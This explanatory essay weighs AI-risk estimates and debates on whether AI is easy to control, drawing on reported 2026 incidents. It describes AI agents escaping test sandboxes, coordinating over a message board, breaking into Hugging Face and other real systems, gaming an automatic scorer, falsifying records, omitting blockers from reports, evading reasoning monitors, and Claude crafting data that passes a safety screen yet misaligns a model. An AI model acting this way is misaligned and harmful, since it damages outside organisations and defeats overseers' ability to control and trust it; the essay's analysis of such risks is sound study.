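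People can therefore estimate a low risk without believing that alignment is easy. These forecasters thought alignment would probably be the harder path but still gave a very low estimate. They trusted people to contain the failures, so anyone who wants to change their minds would have to argue about containment.

Carlsmith's own figure for alignment was lower partly because he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would expose many faults before release. He was more pessimistic about what would follow a failure. He expected early accidents to serve as warnings, but also expected the least careful developers to release risky systems and pressure everyone else to keep up. He still thought $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far short of the end of human control.

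Carlsmith gives a 95% probability to the last premise, that a future run by machines would be a catastrophe, while the superforecasters give it 40%. This gap may not come from a disagreement about AI, because the answer depends partly on what people value, and Carlsmith regards the question as largely philosophical. If the superforecasters used his 95%, the product of their probabilities for all the premises would still be only 0.5%.

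### Problems with multiplying

When the superforecasters estimated the whole chain directly, they gave 1%, five times the product of their answers for the separate steps. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because the product of several medians can differ from the median of people's overall estimates. But we would also expect a difference if people estimating a later step find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have happened.

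Multiplying the probabilities in the chain is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The calmer expert in the invented example gives a 20% chance that nobody corrects the fault in time, which may be sensible for an ordinary fault in an ordinary AI system. But by this step, the developers have already built a superhuman agent with the wrong goals, probably without noticing. In a world where that has happened, tests are likely to be poor and competition fierce, and both would also make the fault harder to correct. If the right figure for that world is 50%, the expert's overall estimate rises from 1% to 2.4%.

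Estimates also depend on how many premises the argument has. Few people like to say they are 99% sure of something, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Someone who assigns 90% to each of ten premises ends up at 35%. To check for this effect, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%. He admits that the test was weak, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also points out that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps.

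A chain also leaves out any route to disaster that skips a step. A developer might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that doesn't fit Carlsmith's description might seek power anyway. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out misuse altogether, and disasters in which misaligned systems do not seek power. The chain would also exclude gradual disempowerment through obedient AI.

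Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, thinks the 5% is much too low and explains where he would go further in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks the premises frame the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The framing matters because multiplying the probabilities of several conditions can make the outcome that requires them look improbable, whether that outcome is disaster or safety. Suppose that safety needs five things to go right, such as a technical solution, enough time to apply it and cooperation between rival developers, and that each has an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance that all five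 go right is then only 33%.

One way to estimate the risk is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to disaster, which suits someone who thinks the world is safe unless several things fail. Another is to multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for safety, which suits someone who thinks the world is in danger unless several things succeed. Much of the disagreement therefore lies in the choice of method, before anyone assigns a probability.

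Carlsmith's answer was also unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for each premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and whatever was on his mind. By May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool for uncertainty that comes from ignorance rather than chance. If a die has a star on one face and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. In the same way, someone who found both invented experts reasonable at every step could honestly answer "between 1% and 20%". A government would learn more from that range than from an unexplained figure of 8%.

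### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field asked experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, to find the beliefs behind their risk estimates. He sent the survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. He found two clusters of beliefs. The first is that AI is a controllable tool. People who expected future AI to have no goals of its own also tended to think that humans could always switch off a badly behaved system and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The second is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so researchers should worry about catastrophe.

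Many individual experts don't fit neatly into either cluster. Some 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a 2% risk deserves serious work and that those who say 50% are exaggerating.

Only 21% of the experts said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Those less familiar with it were somewhat more likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, the disagreement would shrink as more researchers read the arguments.

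His own data give this explanation little support. The correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated was –0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. And 51% of the experts, many of whom did not know the term, agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

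Field also gave each expert a randomly chosen one of four short texts to read. One was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, explains the alignment problem, and another was a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people remained after the reading, and the passages took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It does rule out that a page of good explanation would win over most sceptics.

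Selection explains the correlation at least as well. The handful of safety researchers in the sample knew the terms because of their work, and worry had probably drawn them to that work. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. A few respondents who differ this much from the rest could produce much of such a weak correlation. Recalculating it without them would be a simple check. Concern may also lead people to learn the terms, since people who fear a danger tend to read about it.

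### Eight weeks of argument

A better test is to make sure people who think the risk is low understand the case for concern, then see whether their estimates rise. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, soon after its persuasion tournament had ended with experts and superforecasters far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited eleven concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned group.

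Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for a "crux", an event they could check by 2030 that would change their minds about the long-term risk. Between calls they argued on a private forum. The sceptics also read a series of essays on the case for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

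The two groups' estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

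Both groups could summarise the other's main arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out that group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong. Each group was multiplying probabilities along a different chain of events, and the sceptics may not have seen that the concerned group was doing so.

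The project is strong evidence that low estimates among superforecasters don't come from ignorance, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. The organisers picked the sceptics from people who were still unpersuaded after months of tournament debate, so an ordinary machine-learning researcher might be easier to persuade.

The participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. They asked each person how likely the answer was to be yes and what the risk would be if it was. From those answers, they calculated the risk implied by a no. The table gives the group medians for five of these questions.

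| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned; sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes; if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes; if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25%; 1% | 25%; 23% | 1%; 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%; 5% | 28%; 17% | 1%; 0.02% |
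| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5%; 5% | 2%; 24% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%; 20% | 20%; 24% | 0.12%; 0.1% |

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid deactivation. A yes would raise the typical sceptic's estimate tenfold. But the sceptics thought a yes very unlikely, and the organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly unavoidable when estimates are low, because a person's possible future estimates have to average out to their present one. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%.

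An agreed solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. This fits the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises, since in both projects they expected something other than alignment to keep people safe. Many of the sceptics doubted that even a hostile AI could kill everyone in the time available, so they wanted to know about progress in lethal technology. Both groups paid most attention to their own side. The sceptics' estimate would change a great deal if other superforecasters became more worried, but not at all if leading alignment researchers became less worried.

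The two groups differed most about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Their estimates were closer for the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

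Much of the gap is therefore about how quickly the world will change. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The narrow definition of catastrophe also widened the gap, because it required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. A peaceful takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not have counted.

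The two groups' forecasting records so far give little reason to trust one over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated how soon AI would reach at least one prominent milestone. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

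### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the expectation of slow change into a full account of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, and they reject the comparison with a new intelligent species. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

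The central distinction in "AI as Normal Technology" is between inventing a better method, building useful products with it, and changing how people and organisations work. Laboratories can invent methods quickly, but the other two steps take much longer, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators want evidence. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. If AI spreads in the same way, people will see its faults while the stakes are still small and will have years to correct them.

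Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that an AI system can use only the money, access and authority it has, and that companies have good commercial reasons to grant these gradually. A system that followed orders so literally that a harmless one led to disaster would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a major one. In the four-step chain, this reasoning lowers both the chance that a fault goes uncorrected and the chance that its effects become permanent. They do not offer a probability, and in an earlier essay they argued that all such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

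One reply is that AI can advance in the laboratory before hospitals and factories adopt it. If AI takes over AI research, capabilities could grow very quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy looked much the same. A dangerous system could then exist before slow adoption had exposed any of its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research has its own bottlenecks, such as the need for experiments and feedback from real use. Nobody yet knows how much those bottlenecks would slow research, and much of the dispute over speed depends on that.

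Another reply is that granting AI power gradually protects people only if good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk. It would pass every trial and receive more authority each time. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem for developers to find and fix. They may be right, but the disagreement is then about how well people can inspect an AI system's goals rather than how slowly technology spreads, and the history of electric motors offers no guidance on that.

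Competition could also shorten the trials. A hospital has reason to be careful because it bears the consequences of its own mistakes, but a developer in a race may gain most of the benefit from a risky release while everyone else bears most of the harm. Proponents of the normal-technology view can answer that it is governments' job to correct this, as they have for aircraft and medicines. Their case then depends on how much one trusts regulators, and it is much weaker for systems that developers use only internally, where there is no product to regulate.

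Progress in 2026 has weakened some parts of this account more than others. The year's mathematical results make it hard to argue that machines will remain ordinary assistants in intellectual work. But slow adoption matters least in a field like mathematics, where people can check a proof without rebuilding a factory or asking a regulator for permission. Rapid progress there is compatible with slow change in hospitals and courts. The 2023 forecasters in each group also thought that success in mathematics would reveal little about the danger.

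Even if recent progress made it certain that developers could build the systems Carlsmith describes, that alone would raise his original estimate only from 5% to 8%. A much larger increase would have to come from his later premises. Faster progress could make those premises more likely, since systems that arrive in 2030 leave less time for correction than systems that arrive in 2060.

The hacking incidents of July 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view less well than the mathematics does. The models gained access that nobody had meant to grant, before any customer had adopted them. Switching off guardrails is also less patient and cautious than the view expects companies to be. But people could repair the damage, much as the view predicts. That is reassuring only to the extent that the same methods would work against a system that plans better than the people trying to stop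 it.

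## The argument that AI will be easy to control

In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that AI will be easy to align, even if it plans better than people do. They put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in detail in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). In the comments, where other researchers joined in, Belrose answered Byrnes and pointed out that the 1% estimate excludes misuse.

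### The comparison with people

Pope and Belrose start with how societies control people. Parents can't see inside a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. These are crude tools, yet most children grow up sharing much of their culture's values.

Developers have far better tools for controlling AI than people have for controlling one another. They choose what a model learns from and which outputs to reward. They can read and change every number in its network, and they can restore it to an earlier state and run the same experiment again. AI systems have no legal rights, so developers can lie to a model or rewire it in ways that would be crimes if done to a person. Once they have one controllable model, they can use it to help control the next.

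Byrnes doubts that parents' tools explain much about how children turn out. He thinks children become kind mainly because evolution gave them drives such as compassion. Those drives might take hundreds of lines of code to write as a program, and nobody knows what that code would be. If he is right, the success of crude methods on children is little evidence about AI, because developers would have to create in training the drives that children are born with. Byrnes says this is only an objection to the comparison, not an argument for doom. Even if the comparison fails, developers' advantages could still be large enough to control AI.

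### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2023 both sides had to argue mostly from principle. The incidents of 2026 gave them something to test their claims against.

In May 2026 OpenAI was training a research model that it did not plan to release. In much of this training it cut the AI agents off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents still found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages on a shared internal service. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a breakdown of the service in early July didn't know what the messages meant. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests.

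In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. By 8 July, agents stuck on these tasks had set up a new message board and were looking for answers elsewhere. Within days they were running their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and had taken some private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

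OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to two outside organisations, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents worked out a general way to cheat within hours, then spent most of their later effort making the cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer. The investigators looked only at those seven days, a period OpenAI had chosen, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. They did not assess the company's safeguards.

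After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that in six runs, across three incidents, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The three models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real.

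| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them a security company's | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of it |
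| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further cases of AI agents escaping their tests on 5 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the British evaluation involved agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models.

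### Control over data and rewards

Pope and Belrose write that for AI systems "we are the innate reward system". Belrose explains that training changes a model's network directly, while a parent can only offer a child incentives from outside.

In the discussion of Byrnes's 2023 reply, Sam Marks, another AI researcher, accepts that developers have this advantage. But he worries about what they will reward, because human evaluators reward what looks good to them, which is not always what they want. Suppose a model knows that its overseer presses a thumbs-up button when satisfied. If the button press and the satisfaction always occur together in training, the training doesn't determine which of the two the model will come to pursue. Marks adds that the problem could appear suddenly, because a model can't benefit from tricking its overseers until it is clever enough to do it well.

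Something similar happened at OpenAI, which asked an agent during training to recreate a software package. The agent broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Cheating of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had full control of the rewards but was unknowingly using them to reinforce the cheating.

The July agents also seem to have cared more about the scoring than the task. Most already had the hidden answer, but they had read online that the scorer would also check how they got it. They went on hacking Hugging Face for days, which could not have raised their scores because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check.

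Pope and Belrose could reply that OpenAI found these faults and is correcting them, which is how they expect developers to learn. OpenAI now gives more reward to models that recognise an impossible task and stop. The reply is fair for cheating that people can recognise once they look for it, but Marks worries about cheating that they can't recognise.

Choosing the training data doesn't guarantee the result either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still misalign a small research model. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test shows that screening can fail against a determined opponent who can keep trying. It doesn't show that ordinary data often has hidden effects, and the model was small. But as AI systems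 write more of the data that trains their successors, developers will depend more on such screens.

Pope and Belrose also say that developers fully control a model's "sensory environment", meaning everything it reads or sees. Byrnes objects that developers could control a model's senses without controlling its thoughts, since a person can work out something important about string theory while staring into space. Belrose calls this a weak argument because developers can cut a model's reasoning short, make it explain itself in plain language or return it to an earlier state, and nobody has that control over a person's thoughts.

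In July the developers lost control of the agents' inputs because the agents were writing to one another. One agent recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Developers could in principle control all of a model's inputs, but they would have to isolate the model securely, and more capable models are better at finding flaws in that isolation.

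### Looking inside a model

Pope and Belrose call AI systems "white boxes", because developers can see and change everything in them, and they call human brains "black boxes". Byrnes would rather drop both terms, since different fields use them differently. He agrees that developers can view and adjust billions of weights, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. But he thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model answered "apple" and not "banana". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also objects that having the weights is far from understanding them, and adds that research on understanding them is slow.

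Three years later, researchers have made progress on a narrower goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

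Developers' limited understanding of what happens inside a neural network only partly weakens Pope and Belrose's argument. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training, doesn't require anyone to understand the network, so developers can correct any fault that shows in the outputs without knowing where it is. They do need to look inside when the outputs seem fine but the model's reasons for them are not, and safety researchers worry most about this case.

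Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, which is an easier kind of access. OpenAI had AI monitors that did this, but it wasn't running them on the July tests. When it ran them on the records afterwards, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This strongly supports Belrose's point about making a model explain itself, but the point will hold only while the written reasoning accurately reflects what a model is doing. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new model was better at evading such monitors in some tests.

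### Experiments on identical copies

An AI developer can erase a model's memory of an experiment and repeat it, which a psychologist can't do with a human volunteer. Pope and Belrose argue that this lets developers try many ways of changing a model's behaviour, and test each one in many simulated situations, without the model adapting to them.

Byrnes replies that this works for today's language models because their weights stay fixed during use. He expects the most powerful AI to be more like a brain, which changes as it thinks. Such a system would differ from the one its developers tested as soon as it read something new, such as the day's news. He therefore asked Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay if future AI learns in a very different way. If future AI is trained much like today's models, he finds many of their claims plausible, but also some pessimistic accounts.

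Belrose denied that the case depends on today's kind of model, arguing that developers could let a system go on learning during the experiments, in several environments, and watch what happens. This kind of learning is less stable, but instability hurts a system's abilities as well as its alignment. Byrnes would need a reason to think it hurts alignment much more, and in ways that nobody would notice in testing. That is a reasonable demand, and his reply doesn't meet it. But Belrose's experiments would cover only the environments that developers thought of. The July agents changed one another's behaviour through messages, without any change to their weights, and a test of one agent on its own would have missed that.

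Repeated experiments are also less informative if the model can tell that it is in one, because they may show only how it behaves when tested. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Mythos 5, by contrast, mistook the real world for a simulation, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026.

The method has had successes, however. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. Pope and Belrose had described this process, in which developers reproduce a fault, measure it and compare remedies.

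The lack of legal protection for AI has mattered less than developers' other advantages, but it has lasted so far. OpenAI did not need a court's permission to lock away the research model's weights after the incident. Byrnes thinks more people may come to feel that it is wrong to build only obedient AI with no rights. The freedom to deceive models may also have a drawback, because the more often developers place models in invented situations, the less reason the models have to believe that anything is real.

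### Evolution, jailbreaks and hidden goals

Pessimists often compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training might likewise produce an AI whose goals differ from what its developers rewarded.

Pope answers that evolution and training act on different things. Evolution selects genes, and genes only set up a brain that then learns for itself. As *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* explains, in a version its author no longer endorses, evolution doesn't pass on the values or skills one generation has learned, so the next has to learn them again. Training directly adjusts the network that holds a model's values and skills at every step. Marks agrees that evolution is a misleading guide to many parts of the problem. Pope's answer removes one reason for expecting training to go wrong, but Marks's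 worry about rewards doesn't depend on evolution.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it not to do. Pope and Belrose argue that jailbreaks don't show that AI is uncontrollable, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling AI, with the user taking over from the developer. Marks replies that the developer wanted a model that no prompt could jailbreak, and failed to make one. These arguments address different questions. A jailbroken model still obeys a person, so jailbreaks are poor evidence that AI will escape human control, but good evidence that training can fail under deliberate attack. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) counts resistance to such attacks among the problems still unsolved.

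In 2023, a commenter on Byrnes's reply suggested that AI agents might one day jailbreak other models. Something close to this happened with the agent that mistook another agent's "GO" for permission. Pope and Belrose's answer doesn't apply to that case, because no person had taken control of the agent.

The most serious objection to their case is that a model might be deceptively aligned, which is the kind of danger Carlsmith raised. Such a model hides a goal of its own and behaves well in training to avoid correction. Evan Hubinger had argued that training might favour these models. Countless goals would lead a clever model to behave well in training, he reasoned, so it may be simpler for a network to have some arbitrary goal and work out the good behaviour from it.

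Pope thinks this is wrong about what neural networks tend to learn. They tend to learn short chains of computation, because a short chain uses fewer of the network's layers and so can fit in many different places. A model that reasons from a secret goal to the need to please its trainers uses a longer chain than one that just does what they want. Pope and Belrose add that a secret plan takes up parts of the network that could be doing something useful, so gradient descent would repurpose those parts to improve the model's performance.

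Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. He suspects that brains edit desires with a cruder method than gradient descent, and he expects future AI to work the same way. Belrose asks why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to erase all secret desires.

The argument from gradient descent is strongest when a hidden goal makes the model worse at its training tasks. Gradient descent gives little protection against a goal that barely hurts performance, and none against one that increases the model's reward. If evaluators sometimes reward a convincing lie, training strengthens whatever in the model produced it.

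The incidents of 2026 slightly support the optimists' view. Anthropic found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. Greenblatt reports that the OpenAI agents put great effort into fooling the automatic scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They also discussed much of their cheating openly in their written reasoning, which a model with a carefully hidden goal would avoid. However, more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified records. These were easy to spot and seem to have been trials of the technique, but a model skilled at deception would leave much less evidence.

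### Using each generation to control the next

Developers' current methods may not work on systems far beyond human ability, because people won't be able to judge what those systems do. Pope and Belrose expect developers to avoid this problem by using each generation of AI they can control to help control a slightly more capable one, and so on "even to very high levels of capability".

In the discussion of Byrnes's reply, Ryan Greenblatt accepts this argument if each generation makes sure that the next really shares its aims. But developers may only manage to get useful work out of a new model while monitoring and restrictions stop it from causing a catastrophe. The model would then be safe to use but not trustworthy, so it would be a poor choice to supervise its successor. Greenblatt gives the example of AI systems that are all secretly misaligned once they are smarter than people. They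 work well, and every step looks like a success, until they reach tasks that people can't check. Then they turn on people.

A small risk at each step also adds up. Suppose superintelligence is ten generations away and nobody can repair a failed step. To keep the total risk at 1%, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. At 98% per step, the total risk would be about 18%. Later generations might repair earlier mistakes, which would make these figures too pessimistic, but a misaligned generation might hide those mistakes instead.

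Greenblatt is fairly hopeful about using AI of roughly human ability for safety research, but he put the risk of catastrophe from such systems at around 15% by default, because companies will run huge numbers of them at high speed. He doubted that faster research would necessarily be enough, since safety might need the equivalent of the 300 best researchers working for 500 years. He was somewhat optimistic only if developers could gain a delay of one to three years at the critical point. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, objected that AI would speed up everyone's work, including that of people building dangerous systems. Greenblatt replied that safety research could still finish first if it needed less work than building an uncontrollable AI.

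Marks thought this was probably his main disagreement with Pope and Belrose. He considered a risk estimate below 1% too low without a concrete plan for passing alignment on. Belrose thought a sudden leap in ability was "absurdly unlikely" and expected the methods to carry over even if one happened. Marks's objection also applies to gradual progress, and Belrose didn't answer it in these comments.

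Developers already rely on AI to supervise AI. OpenAI's monitors are AI systems, and its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July. The METR and Redwood investigators also used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help them read the transcripts, but it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Platformer quotes them as saying they "cannot rule out" that it lied in some of its analysis, though they noticed no such lie. This is a small version of the problem Greenblatt raises. People who need an AI supervisor because they can't do the checking themselves can't easily tell whether it is honest.

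### Whether newer models behave better

Windows on Theory observed in March 2026 that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed their developers' written rules. If control were becoming harder as AI improved, we would expect the opposite. But Windows on Theory judged the improvement still too small for the higher stakes that come with greater ability. A model that misbehaves half as often can still be more dangerous if each failure does ten times the damage.

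Some specialists have become less worried. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. These changes are notable because the field attracts people who worry about AI, but both men changed their minds before the summer's incidents, and Dalrymple's new estimate is still at least five times Pope and Belrose's.

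In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped by itself, and it had already broken into a real company. Anthropic says the model's decision to stop is consistent with better judgement in more advanced models, but warns that three incidents in different circumstances are not a controlled comparison. Some of the OpenAI agents also behaved well. A few read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part, and others sabotaged transfers of private data.

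The evidence from OpenAI's later models is mixed. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product greatly reduced these omissions. These results don't suggest that control is breaking down, but an AI that leaves out its failures is harder to supervise, and the results come from a model that is also better at recognising tests.

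### How each side reads the incidents

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, thought the Hugging Face incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes Cotra's observation that the agents often wanted to help their "peers" even when this didn't help with their own tasks. Marks had guessed in 2023 that AI systems that dealt mostly with one another might come to care about one another rather than people. OpenAI has a simpler explanation, that the agents were applying the teamwork habits it had taught them in training. Either way, hundreds of agents cooperated on something no person had asked for. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told WNYC that no language model had previously shown so much autonomy in a hacking operation.

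In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) compares OpenAI's tests to crashing cars without seat belts and airbags, since the company ran the agents without many of the protections in its customers' versions. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objects to the word "rogue" because OpenAI had told the models to do as well as possible on a hacking test. Lawfare finds it revealing that OpenAI's first account didn't describe the failure as negligence or a badly configured test environment. Anthropic, whose test environment was misconfigured, regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

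The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured supports Hanania's comparison to a car without airbags. But unlike a car, the agents looked for a way out of the test. They also did far more than the test required, and some of them knew they were going beyond it. Known safeguards would probably have stopped the incident, so it is weak evidence that people can't control such agents. It is much stronger evidence that training alone had not made the agents trustworthy.

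In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the writer Scott Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from the limited damage. He argues that when the first cloud of a hurricane brings only light rain, people learn that the hurricane is real but very little about how bad it will be. This is a good reply to anyone who judges the danger by the damage so far. But Alexander assumes that later incidents will be worse, and Pope and Belrose would expect developers to learn from each one.

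If negligence was the cause, that would not show that the optimists are right. Byrnes argued in 2023 that he would expect an AI takeover even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it. Some would want an AI that pursued a goal as single-mindedly as possible, to make money or win a war. Others would think the danger was imaginary, or would experiment to see what happened. The more people could build powerful AI, the more likely it would be that one of them would lose control of it. OpenAI, for example, had monitors that would have caught its agents, but had not switched them on for the tests that needed them.

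Belrose answered that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for thousands of years, and that good AI should be able to do the same to rogue AI. Byrnes thinks the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier, and leans towards pessimism. Belrose weakly expects defence to win, "mainly through centralization-of-power effects". This reason is awkward for anyone who argues that powerful AI should be in many hands because it is easy to control. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon, and people who run those models can leave the safeguards off.

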